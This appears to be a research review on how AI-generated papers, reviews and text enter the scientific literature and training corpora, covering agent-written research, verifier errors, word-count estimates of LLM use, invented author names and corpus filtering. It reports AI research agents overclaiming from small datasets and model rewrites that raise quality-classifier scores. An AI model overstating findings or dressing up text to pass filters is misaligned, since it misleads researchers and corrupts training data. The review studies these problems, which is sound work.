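Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an AI agent the central question of each of two papers. Both had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agent could not have found the answers online or in its training data. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded its work.

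The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, but the original authors rejected both papers. One scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated one of the tasks and failed in much the same ways.

One question was how to detect when a model's incoming data no longer resembles its training data. The agent tried six statistics computed from the model's internals, found no advantage, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". If a journal had published the paper, a later model could have learned from it a sweeping negative claim based on six failed attempts.

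Kirgis and colleagues examined the code and logs and found no significant attempt by the agents to hide or misrepresent results. One agent noticed a statistical error that had briefly appeared to reverse its finding, and the other ran a late test that overturned its own main claim. They also produced some minor findings that interested the original authors. The main problem was that the agents drew broad conclusions from small or hand-picked datasets, which a check of the code alone would not have caught.

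Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues say they could study only two papers because each review takes days and requires an expert on the exact question. Checks of this kind therefore cannot easily keep up with generated research.

Ordinary peer review is faster but less reliable. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. Developers can also submit many generated papers and report only the acceptances. One of three manuscripts from the AI Scientist-v2 system scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop, but passing such an unreliable review adds little evidence that the paper's claims are true.

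### Verifiers that share the generator's errors

Because expert review is slow, developers may use another language model as the verifier. Both models have probably learned from many of the same papers, so the verifier may miss false claims that the first model reproduces.

Suppose 40% of a generator's yes-or-no claims are wrong, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct claims and 10% of the wrong ones. Of the accepted claims, 93% are then correct. Now suppose the verifier has learned half of the generator's errors and always accepts those, but still rejects 90% of the others. It then accepts 55% of the wrong claims, and only 71% of the accepted claims are correct. About nine in ten of the accepted errors are shared by both models. A second verifier trained on the same papers would probably accept many of them too, so adding more such verifiers is a poor substitute for an experiment.

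In the summary experiment by Feng and colleagues, Llama-3, a stronger model, was hardly better than random at selecting Llama-2's summaries, while Llama-2 improved on its original performance when it selected its own. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 favoured summaries that were easy to learn from. The summaries also covered articles outside Llama-2's original training set, which added new information. In the eigenvalue experiment, where the model chose among its own answers to the same question, selection did not help. The summary result therefore shows that a model that writes better summaries can be worse at selecting them, but it does not show that a model can detect false information it has learned.

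Models that share training data can still reach different judgements. When Melissa Lee of Monash University asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check one of OpenAI's prominent new mathematical results, the model dismissed it as a serious hallucination, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). This doesn't show that the proof is wrong. A verifier that rejects most surprising claims would exclude discoveries as well as errors.

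The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues also got AI reviews of their drafts. In fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the flaws that the human experts later considered most serious. But it listed them among many minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. An external AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight. Since both final papers were bad, these reviews don't show whether the stricter reviewer could tell good papers from bad ones or rejected everything.

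### AI reviewers trained on AI reviews

A peer-review experiment by Ho and colleagues shows what can happen when a verifier learns from generated judgements. The first reviewer was Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, trained on official reviews from 2018 to 2023. Four successors started from its weights and trained in the same way, but it had written 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of their training reviews, and the rest were official. The successors then reviewed 2,000 papers held out of training.

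The researchers used entropy to measure how varied the ratings were. Entropy is higher when a reviewer spreads ratings more evenly across more of the scale. To compare the content of reviews, they had another model turn each review into a list of numbers, with similar lists for reviews that have similar meanings. They also counted how often a rating matched at least one official reviewer's rating.

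Replacing a third of the official reviews in the training data with generated ones narrowed the ratings about as much as replacing all of them. The entropy of the ratings fell from 2.31 to 2.14 with 33% generated reviews, and was 2.18 with 100%. The distance between reviews of the same paper shrank more steadily as the generated share rose, from 0.159 to 0.153, 0.147 and 0.142. In one example, the successor model trained on official reviews raised several separate weaknesses, while the one trained only on generated reviews kept repeating that the results were "not convincing enough".

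For a verifier, the most worrying change is that weak papers more often get borderline scores. When an official reviewer had given a paper a 3, the successor trained on official reviews gave it a 5 or 6, close to the borderline for acceptance, 54.7% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the successor trained only on generated reviews. If developers used the latter to filter papers for a training corpus, more weak papers would probably get through. However, Ho and colleagues did not test whether those papers contained false claims. Official ratings are also an uncertain guide to quality, and more varied reviews are not necessarily better.

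They then trained two of the successors for another round, one whose earlier training data had included no generated reviews and one whose earlier data had been 33% generated. When this round used only official reviews, the two models wrote about equally varied reviews. When it used 33%, 66% or 100% generated reviews, the model with the earlier exposure wrote reviews of the same paper that were 3.0%, 5.1% and 7.9% more alike, respectively, than the other model's. Each model trained on reviews written by its own predecessor, so the difference may come from the starting weights, the generated reviews or both.

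Ho and colleagues also tried to repair the successor trained only on generated reviews. Instead of retraining it, they used activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). For 500 papers, they compared the model's activations for an official review with those for its own review. They averaged the differences and added a quarter of that average to its last layer's activations whenever it wrote a review.

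| Measure | Official reviews only | Generated reviews only | Generated only, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating matches an official one | 74.6% | 72.5% | 73.4% |
| Entropy of ratings | 2.31 | 2.18 | 2.20 |
| Spread of reviews across papers | 0.610 | 0.579 | 0.585 |
| Distance between reviews of the same paper | 0.159 | 0.142 | 0.132 |

Steering restored almost half of the lost agreement with official ratings but only about an eighth of the lost entropy, and it made reviews of the same paper even more alike. It also raised agreement from 73.9% to 75.4% in TrustReviewer, a separate model that Ho and colleagues trained on 112,743 official reviews. TrustReviewer never trained on deliberately generated reviews, so its score does not show that steering can protect a reviewer from the loop. Its training data ran to 2025, and Ho and colleagues could not rule out that some of the official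 reviews were written with AI.

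## Measurements of AI-written text in the scientific literature

Researchers can count words across a large collection of papers to estimate what share of them language models have affected. This method does not require them to determine whether a model helped to write any particular paper, which is hard to do.

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) examined 15.1 million abstracts in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. For each word, the study compared the share of 2024 abstracts that contained it with the share expected from its trend in 2021 and 2022, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Epidemiologists use a similar method to estimate a pandemic's death toll, comparing total deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

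In 2024, 454 words appeared in abstracts much more often than expected from their earlier trends. The pandemic had produced at most 190 such words in one year, and almost all of them were about the subject matter, such as "respiratory". Almost all the 2024 words were stylistic. "Delves", for example, appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. New research topics are a poor explanation for the increase, because a paper on any topic can use such words.

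### How a word count becomes a share

The word "these" appeared in 50% of the abstracts from December 2025 in PubMed Central, a repository of open-access biomedical papers. It would have appeared in 33% if the earlier trend had continued. LLMs therefore affected at least 17% of the abstracts, assuming that nothing else changed how often people use the word.

The true number could be much higher. Some authors who used an LLM would have written "these" anyway, and some abstracts that went through an LLM still do not contain it. Holzwarth and colleagues write this as an equation. Let β be the share of abstracts written with some help from an LLM, p_human the share of human-written abstracts that contain the word, p_LLM the same share for LLM-assisted abstracts, and q the share observed in the whole collection. Then

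q = (1 − β) × p_human + β × p_LLM

β = (q − p_human) / (p_LLM − p_human)

p_LLM is unknown because nobody knows which abstracts an LLM helped to write, but it cannot be more than 1. Setting it to 1 gives the smallest possible β, which is 0.17/0.67, or 25%. If only 58% of LLM-assisted abstracts contain "these", β is 0.17/0.25, or 68%. The count for this one word is consistent with any share of LLM-assisted abstracts from 25% to 100%.

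A large percentage increase in a rare word is weak evidence of widespread LLM use. Kousha and Thelwall (2026) report in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* that use of "delve" rose by 1,500% across six databases. If an increase of that size took a word from 0.1% of papers to 1.6%, it would show LLM use in only about 1.5% of papers.

A direct estimate, unlike a lower bound, requires a value for p_LLM. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, had an LLM write sample text and measured its word frequencies. This works only if scientists use similar models in similar ways. Holzwarth and colleagues avoided the problem by counting papers that contain at least one word from a large set. If nearly every LLM-assisted paper contains at least one of these words, p_LLM is close to 1 and the lower bound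 is close to the true share.

But if the set is too large, nearly every human-written paper also contains one of the words, which leaves little room for an increase and makes the estimate unstable. Holzwarth and colleagues ranked 379 style words by frequency and tried sets with 19 different cut-offs. They discarded any set that gave a standard error above 2.5 percentage points and kept the highest remaining estimate.

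In a simulation with 100,000 simulated documents per year, this procedure recovered the true share to within 2 percentage points. But the simulated people never changed how they wrote, and the simulated LLM affected every document it touched in the same way. So the test doesn't show whether the old trend still predicts human writing in 2025, or whether a light grammar check by an LLM adds any of the words.

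### Why 13.5% became 31%

Kobak and colleagues estimated that LLMs processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. They measured how far the share of abstracts containing certain words exceeded the expected share. The excess was 13.6 percentage points for a set of 291 rare words and 13.4 for a set of ten common words. Holzwarth and colleagues, a team that includes two of the same researchers, put the 2024 figure at 31%.

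Most of the difference between the 13.5% and 31% estimates probably comes from the method. The earlier figure is the plain gap, q − p_human, which misses every LLM-assisted abstract that would have contained one of the words anyway. If about 56% of abstracts would have contained one, a gap of 13.5 points corresponds to 0.135/0.44, or 31%. This calculation is only illustrative, because the new study also chose its words differently, used a longer trend and covered only open-access papers with a standard structure. The higher estimate therefore does not mean that LLM use more than doubled. Kobak and colleagues had already suggested that the true figure might be above 30%, because their lower bounds were that high in the groups of papers where LLM use was easiest to detect.

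### Open-access biomedical papers

Holzwarth and colleagues applied the new method to 1,194,287 English-language papers published from 2017 to 2025, each with an Introduction, Methods, Results and Discussion. They estimated the share of papers showing signs of LLM-assisted writing or editing in each section and in all four combined. They repeated the analysis on random 255-word passages because a longer text gives an LLM more chances to use one of the words.

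| Part of the paper | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 | 255-word passages, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 11% | 34% | 50% | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 11% | 29% | 46% | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 11% | 30% | 47% | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 14% | 43% | 68% | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% | 40% |

The 89% figure includes any paper in which an LLM left signs anywhere in about 5,000 words. For training data, the 40% figure for random passages is more relevant, because a model learns from all the text in a paper. It is probably somewhat low, since averaging the passage estimates for the four sections, weighted by their typical lengths, gives about 49%. So in December 2025, LLMs had probably affected around half of the passages in these papers, though they may have changed only a few words in some passages.

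#### How far to trust the estimates

The estimates depend on knowing how people would have written without LLMs, which gets harder each year. Holzwarth and colleagues mention evidence that people have begun to pick up LLM vocabulary in speech. If people also use that vocabulary when writing without an LLM, the method wrongly counts their papers as LLM-assisted.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in human writing. In one version of the analysis, 95% of papers from 2025 contained at least one word from the set, and the estimated share of LLM-assisted papers was 68%. This implies that about 84% of papers would have contained at least one of the words without LLMs. If changes in human writing had raised that figure to 88%, the estimate would fall to 58%.

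Other changes lower the estimate. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" became much less common in abstracts soon after people pointed it out as a sign of ChatGPT in early 2024, while "significant" kept increasing. Authors who remove the best-known words from an LLM's draft make its influence harder to measure. The estimate also depends on which words are used to calculate it. The 68% estimate used a fixed set, while the set chosen to suit full papers gave 77% for the same year.

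The estimates for 2025 vary widely between countries, from 85% in South Korea and 82% in China to 39% in the United States and 28% in the United Kingdom. The combined estimate is 37% for countries where most people speak English natively and 72% for all others. Many authors use LLMs to translate their text into English or correct their English, which probably explains much of the difference. But Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may simply be better at noticing and deleting an LLM's odd word choices.

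These differences also expose a weakness in the equation, which assumes that papers written without an LLM are typical of papers in general. In 2022, 92% of papers from the mainly English-speaking countries contained at least one word from the fixed set, compared with 79% elsewhere. If papers written without LLMs now come disproportionately from English-speaking countries, p_human is too low for them and the overall estimate is too high. An average of the two groups' estimates, weighted by their numbers of papers since 2017, is about 61%, below the 68% for the whole collection. The gap is consistent with this bias, although the separate estimates for the two groups could also be too low.

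### Computer science

Liang and colleagues analysed 1.1 million preprints and published papers from January 2020 to September 2024. To get examples of LLM writing, they had a model reduce paragraphs from papers to outlines and then expand the outlines into paragraphs. The content stayed roughly the same, so most differences in wording should come from the model. They then calculated the mix of human and LLM sentences that best fit the word frequencies in new papers.

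By September 2024, LLMs had substantially modified an estimated 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts and 19.6% of those in introductions. The figures were 7.7% and 4.1% for mathematics, and 8.9% and 9.4% for a group of Nature journals. The estimation method also gave 2% to 3% in these fields just before ChatGPT's release, so a small part of each estimate is probably error.

These are shares of sentences, but people often misreport them as shares of papers. For example, Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*, writes that up to 22% of computer science papers show signs of LLM input. The original study's abstract also gives the figure as if it applied to papers. If LLMs rewrote half the sentences in each abstract they modified, 22.5% of sentences would correspond to 45% of abstracts.

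The two studies also treat light editing differently. When Liang and colleagues had an LLM proofread abstracts, their estimate rose by about one percentage point, whereas the biomedical study counts any editing that introduces one of the words it tracks. The computer science figures end 15 months before December 2025, and the method behind them tends to underestimate high shares. The estimates of 22.5% and 89% therefore do not contradict each other.

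Other disagreements come from the assumptions about p_LLM. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 produced estimates of 35% and 18%, and they attribute the difference to the prompts and models used to generate the LLM text. *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (Siler, 2026) estimated that 57% of papers from four large publishers in 2025 involved LLMs. Siler compared the rate of LLM-associated words per thousand in papers from before and after 2022. According to Holzwarth and colleagues, his method assumes that human and LLM writing never use these words at the same rate. If the rates overlap, the method misses some LLM-assisted papers. His papers also covered more fields, so one would not expect his estimate to match the 77% for biomedicine exactly.

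### What authors report

The results of surveys on scientists' LLM use depend heavily on the question asked. Holzwarth and colleagues collected ten such surveys from 2023 onwards. The earliest, from 2023, found that 20% to 27% of respondents used LLMs for some kind of writing or editing. In a survey of 816 researchers between November 2023 and April 2024, 43% said they used them directly for writing. By mid-2025, over 70% of respondents to a survey by the publisher Wiley said they used them for writing assistance.

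Holzwarth and colleagues find it reassuring that this last figure agrees with their own estimates. The agreement is only a rough check, because surveys count people and word studies count papers. If each of three authors independently had a 40% chance of using an LLM on a paper, at least one of them would do so on 78% of papers. But someone who uses an LLM for writing may not use it for every paper. Respondents may also hide their use, and people interested in AI may be more likely to answer.

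Liang and colleagues read 200 computer science papers from February 2024 and found that only two disclosed using an LLM to write them. A developer who relied on disclosures to identify LLM-assisted papers would therefore have missed most of them.

### Invented authors

Names can also reveal AI-generated papers. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked language models to invent experts and found that certain names recurred within each model family. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, used the name Elena Vasquez in about two thirds of its answers when asked for one expert. When asked for two, it paired her with Marcus Chen 23% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT models often used Elara Voss. These patterns can change quickly between versions. Elena Vasquez appeared in only 6% of answers from the later Claude Sonnet 4.6.

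They then looked for these names in academic databases. Their largest find was on Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. Anyone with a free account can upload a document there and receive a DOI, a permanent identifier that journals use for their papers. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo for *Journal of Functional Materials* and *Journal of Computer Engineering*, two journal titles that had appeared alongside invented authors, rather than for the names themselves. Neither title has an entry in Crossref, the main registry of journal DOIs.

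The search returned 1,661 records. Six were copies of real papers from a journal with a similar name. The other 1,655 listed the unregistered journals as their source, and none linked to a publisher's version. Most had false dates. The uploader had entered a year between 2020 and 2023, but according to the registry's timestamps, 99% received their DOIs in March or April 2026. Brzozowski and Chung count 991 uploads in March and 666 in April, two more than 1,655 in total, so at least one of these numbers is slightly wrong.

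Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers. Because the search did not include her name, this is good evidence that a language model supplied at least some of the author names. It is weaker evidence about the other names, since most of the common ones did not stand out in the tests of models. The false dates and missing journals show that somebody fabricated publication details on a large scale, but not that a model wrote every document.

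#### Whether the records reached academic search engines

As of May 2026, Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, had indexed none of the 1,655 Zenodo records, but it did contain two papers under the name Elara Voss. One came from a conference in North Macedonia and had a valid DOI. The other appeared in a journal on a well-known list of suspected predatory publishers and gave a false affiliation with the Max Planck research institutes.

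Brzozowski and Chung found 436 publication records with invented authors on ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists. They report that Google Scholar indexes such pages without verifying them. One ResearchGate profile listed 35 papers on subjects from oil refining to medical imaging. One of those papers named both Aris Thorne and Elena Vasquez as co-authors, although the two names come from models made by competing companies.

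The number of ResearchGate pages that combined the surnames of invented authors rose to 62 in April 2026, while combinations of ordinary surnames stayed between 2 and 11 a month. The searches for ordinary surnames covered fewer pages of results, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but the sharp rise from December 2025 suggests that more people were uploading papers under invented names.

The Zenodo records could still spread, because any index that collects data from DataCite, the registry for Zenodo's DOIs, can import them. In an interview for *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026), Brzozowski said that pages containing these names are now entering the training data of other models, which may start using the names too. Readers would then no longer be able to tell from a name which model had produced a document.

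### Wording and the origin of claims

Counts of words typical of AI-written text cannot show whether a model polished a paper's English or supplied its claims. They can also miss a claim that came from a model. If a researcher takes an untested claim about a gene from a model and describes it in a review in her own words, the review may contain none of the words being counted.

The 89% estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of papers with claims, data or analyses that came from a model. Andrew Gray of University College London similarly says that detection tools cannot distinguish text that an AI wrote completely from text in which it only corrected grammar, as 王 reports in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (2026). In the same article, Kobak says signs of LLM use in Results sections are a particular concern because LLMs can invent data.

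In a survey that *Nature* published in 2025, 28% of 5,229 researchers said they had used AI to edit a paper, but only 8% said they had used it to write a first draft. A first draft written by AI may still report experiments that people designed and carried out.

If a developer removed every paper with signs of LLM use from a training corpus, the corpus would lose most recent biomedical results from South Korea and China but could still include the review with the untested gene claim.

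## What scientific training corpora admit and what they record about origin

Developers of open training corpora filter papers by licence, language, text quality and duplication. The review article with the untested gene claim would probably pass all these checks, because none of them concerns where a claim came from.

### From the journal to the corpus

Suppose the review appears in an open-access journal under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. PubMed Central stores a copy, and the authors may also have posted a preprint and put a third copy in their university's repository. A training corpus can include any of these three copies.

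*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-terabyte corpus of openly licensed text from 30 sources. The corpus includes medical papers from PubMed Central. It also includes the full text of openly licensed papers, and the abstracts of all others, from arXiv, a preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science. Another source is peS2o, a collection of text extracted from open-access PDFs and based on the older S2ORC. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues gathered all this in late 2024. By then, according to Holzwarth and colleagues, about half of that year's open-access biomedical papers showed signs of LLM use.

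The Common Pile has a rule against LLM-generated text for a legal reason. Nobody has settled who may license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text, so Kandpal and colleagues "avoid synthetic content that was generated by an LLM". This excludes datasets whose makers say that a model wrote them, but not a journal article that contains a model's guess.

They were much stricter about licences. They left out OpenAlex, a large index of scholarly works, because they could not be confident that its licence information came from the copyright holders. A developer could in principle demand the same confidence about who or what originated a claim, but few sources record that.

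*Olmo 3* (2025) describes Dolma 3, the successor to the Dolma corpus. Its developers replaced peS2o with a new collection drawn from 238 million academic PDFs, with a cut-off date of December 2024. They removed near-duplicates and personal information and applied rule-based quality filters. None of these steps tests whether a model wrote a paper or whether a journal has retracted it.

Converting a PDF to plain text can also remove the evidence for a claim. *SciLaD* (2025), a corpus of scientific papers, keeps paragraphs and captions but drops equations and the contents of tables, because their quality varied too much depending on how the PDF was made. If a laboratory tested the gene, such a corpus would include the sentence reporting the result but not the table of measurements, so the study would look more like a review that repeats the claim.

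Some developers have a language model edit the papers before training. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026) describes instructing a model to delete unwanted content and correct obvious scanning errors while preserving all academic value. The developers based these instructions on 40 reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.0 wrote about a sample of 20 documents. This editing can make a garbled scan readable, but it can also add model output to a paper from 1995. If the model guesses a smudged number wrongly, its guess enters the corpus as the paper's own result.

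Outsiders can follow a paper this far only in open corpora. Anyone can download Llama 3 and Mixtral, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues point out in *The FineWeb Datasets* that the models' training datasets are not public and that "very little is known about how they were created". Companies that keep their models private, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, publish only general descriptions of their training data, so outsiders cannot check which papers these companies train on, how they filter them, or what they do when a journal retracts one.

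### Copies and paraphrases

Deduplication removes a large part of what a crawler collects. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus built from 26 crawls of German academic websites, started with 799 million extracted texts, of which 122 million were unique.

Exact text matching misses different versions of the same paper, so *Africa-Papers* (2026) also compares DOIs, titles and repository identifiers. Its developers discarded 145,421 duplicates. This method would reduce the three copies of the gene review to one, unless the title had changed and the copies had different identifiers. The two later papers that cite the review would stay, since they are different papers.

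Many developers also look for near-duplicates with a method called MinHash. In *SciLaD*, the program lists every run of five consecutive words in a document. The similarity of two documents is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of distinct runs in the two combined. Comparing every pair of documents in full would take too long, so the program uses 112 hash functions, each of which turns a run into a random-looking number, and keeps only the smallest number each function produces for a document. For each function, the probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals their similarity, so the program can compare these 112 numbers instead of the full documents.

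This works well for copies but badly for paraphrases. Suppose a model replaces one word in ten, spread at random through a paper. A run of five words survives unchanged with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so the similarity is

0.59 / (2 − 0.59) = 0.42

If the program splits the 112 numbers into 14 groups of eight and flags two documents when all eight numbers match in at least one group, it will flag this pair about 1% of the time. If the model had replaced only one word in fifty, the similarity would be 0.82 and the program would flag the pair 97% of the time.

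A light rewrite can therefore make a copy look like a new document. A later paper that restates the gene claim in different words will share almost no runs of words with the review. Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because the method compares only wording. Two laboratories that independently confirm the same result may describe it in similar words, and removing one of their papers would discard real evidence.

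Deduplication can also destroy information about origin, because if a developer keeps one copy of a text and no record of the others, nobody can later see where and when the others appeared. *RefinedGAW* keeps this information for every duplicate. In its collection, 58% of the unique PDF texts appear in more than one crawl. If one of those crawls took place before late 2022, ChatGPT cannot have written the text.

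### Quality filters and fluent prose

Web pages that repeat the gene claim often have to pass a learned quality filter. The developer trains a small classifier on examples of good text and of ordinary web text, uses it to score every page, and keeps the pages with the highest scores.

The examples of good text sometimes come from language models. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) lists sentences from a sufficiently good language model as one possible source. *MiniCPM4* (2025) included model-written text in the style of textbooks, and *GneissWeb* (2025) trained one classifier on a mixture of synthetic text and pages that a model had rated as highly educational. A classifier trained this way could easily learn to score text higher when it reads like a model's writing.

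Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested something close to this. They had Qwen 2.5 72B, a large language model, rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. Three widely used classifiers then scored both versions from 0 to 5. The last column shows how many of the pages that originally scored 2 or lower reached a threshold of 3 after the rewrite.

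| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Newly admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

In each of 26 subject areas, the FineWeb-Edu classifier gave the rewritten pages higher average scores. This is good evidence that a model can get a page past the filter by changing its style. It does not show that the classifiers score prose higher because a model wrote it, since nobody compared the rewrites with Wikipedia-style versions written by people. Some rewritten pages may also have been better to read. The distinction between style and authorship matters little for a training corpus, because anyone can easily get this style from a chatbot.

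Part of the problem may come from the ratings used to train the classifiers. When students rated 100 of the pages by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of the language model that had supplied the training ratings. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had selected pages on which rewriting changed the classifier's score the most, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages.

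*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested standard filters on generated text that people had put online for AI crawlers to find. The learned classifiers failed to separate it from genuine text and scored some of it higher.

These tests used web text rather than scientific papers. Science was among the highest-scoring subjects in the study by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, so a journal article would probably pass whether or not a model helped write it. The preference matters more for blog posts and summaries that repeat an article's claims.

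A filter's bias can also carry over into the output of models trained on the text it selects. *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training* (2024) reports that a classifier given model-generated text could identify, with 89% accuracy, which of three filtered corpora the model had trained on. If a filter selects for encyclopaedic prose, models trained on its selection may write more of it, and their output may then pass the next filter more easily. That last step is a plausible guess, since the study did not filter the generated text again.

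### Retracted papers and missing null results

A corpus of only human-written papers would still give a distorted picture of science. Journals retract some papers after developers have collected them. Researchers are also less likely to publish null results, where a study looked for an effect and did not find one, than positive ones. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) argues that AI research systems inherit and amplify these distortions.

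Chauhan defines the null result gap as the share of claims a literature presents as successful minus the share that are true. In psychology, a large project repeated 100 studies and got the original result in about 36% of them. If papers present about 92% of their hypotheses as successful, the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan's rough estimates are 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

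A true effect can fail to appear in a repeat study, so the real gap in psychology may be smaller than 0.56, but its direction is well supported. A world model that learned from the papers alone how often hypotheses succeed would give a typical psychology finding a starting probability of about 92%, far more than the repeat studies justify.

Chauhan then estimates how much an AI system adds to the problem. The system may favour positive evidence when it retrieves papers, when it writes about them and when another model judges the result. Chauhan assigns these stages factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which multiply to 2.18. This figure is only illustrative, because the factors were inspired by other studies and nobody measured them in an AI research system. The retrieval factor also draws partly on evidence that researchers publish strong results more often, which the null result gap already includes,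 so the calculation counts some of the same bias twice. Chauhan says that the argument holds with smaller factors, but any three factors above 1 have a product above 1.

This argument is mostly about retrieval. Training matters mainly as a starting point, because the model has learned from the same one-sided literature. Chauhan also predicts that the gap will grow if generated papers return to the corpus without a record of failed tests, but does not measure this.

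The strongest evidence in *Dead Science Walking* comes from two tests of chatbots by other researchers. In one, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that had been retracted or had raised other concerns, and none of the reports mentioned the retractions or concerns. In the other, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell papers in their answers. Chatbots can clearly pass on retracted work, but Chauhan's description of the tests does not show whether the models had learned the claims in training or read them while answering.

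### Disclosure statements and journal policies

The simplest record of origin is a statement by the authors. *Closing the Loop*, for example, lists what its authors did and did not use AI for. Such a statement would help a developer distinguish prose that a model polished from a claim that it supplied.

Many journals now have rules on authors' use of generative AI. A 2023 study cited by Wang and colleagues found guidance on generative AI at 87 of 100 highly ranked journals, but at only 24 of the 100 largest publishers. In 2024, 78 of the top 100 medical journals had guidance. The rules differ widely in what authors may do and what they must disclose. Among machine-learning conferences, for instance, COLM requires authors to disclose substantive AI assistance, while AISTATS lets authors use AI as long as they take responsibility for the paper.

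Authors may not follow disclosure rules. Liang and colleagues read 200 computer science papers and found only two that disclosed LLM use. Wang and colleagues report that detected AI-assisted writing grew at similar rates in journals with and without AI policies. This is weak evidence about whether the policies work, because the comparison lacked their adoption dates and measured AI use, which a disclosure rule need not reduce.

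An author can write a disclosure statement in a few minutes, but readers or editors may think less of the paper because of it. Developers will find it hard to use the statement unless the journal also publishes it in a standard, machine-readable form. From a sentence such as "we used ChatGPT to improve the manuscript", they can't tell whether ChatGPT suggested a gene named in the paper. For the statement to be useful in training a world model, authors would have to say which claims came from AI and how they checked them.

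### Moderation on arXiv and separate repositories

arXiv now bans authors for a year if it catches them submitting AI-generated work, as Maiberg reports. The threat may discourage careless submissions. But a ban only affects authors whom arXiv catches, and it does not label the other papers in the collection. It may also make authors less willing to admit what a model contributed. Moderators have to spend time on each case, and a wrong decision would keep a researcher off the main preprint server in their field for a year.

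A separate repository for AI-written papers avoids some of these problems, because the location of a paper shows its origin. OpenAI's collection of 722 mathematical manuscripts works this way. A developer can leave out the whole collection or admit only the results with Lean proofs. But good results may get less attention there than in a journal.

Separate repositories for AI-written work depend on authors willing to use them. Whoever uploaded the backdated records to Zenodo is unlikely to have chosen a repository labelled as such. The label is also lost when a researcher reads a manuscript in one of these repositories and repeats its claim in an ordinary paper.

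### Retraction flags

Retractions are easier to track than AI use because public records of them exist. The Retraction Watch database contains well over 50,000 entries, and Crossref also records retractions. A developer who keeps the DOI of every paper can easily match the corpus against these records, then remove the retracted papers or train on them with a warning attached. Matching is much harder without the DOIs.

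Retracting a paper after a model has trained on it does not change the model's weights. Removing the paper from the next corpus still leaves every later article that relied on it. Most unsupported claims never lead to a retraction. Nobody would retract the gene review over one plausible suggestion that turned out to be wrong.

Chauhan proposes that tests of AI research systems include a retraction score. The score is 1 minus the share of supporting citations that refer to retracted papers without a warning. One such citation among 500 gives 0.998, which is about what Chauhan expects from a system that cites broadly, because retractions are rare. The score is therefore useful only on topics with many retracted papers.

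Chauhan also wants publishers to require a "training corpus card" for AI-assisted research. It would list the corpus's sources and cut-off date, the share of null results, how the developer handles retractions, and whether generated papers can enter later corpora. The card would take little work for developers of open corpora, who already publish most of this information. Companies with closed models would have to reveal information they now keep secret, and outsiders couldn't verify their answers without access.

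### Snapshots from before late 2022

A developer can avoid nearly all chatbot text by using only documents collected before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Some existing collections are old enough for this. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) uses DCLM-Pool, which contains pre-2023 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive. According to the paper, DCLM-Pool probably contains little AI-generated text, and newer crawls probably contain a growing share.

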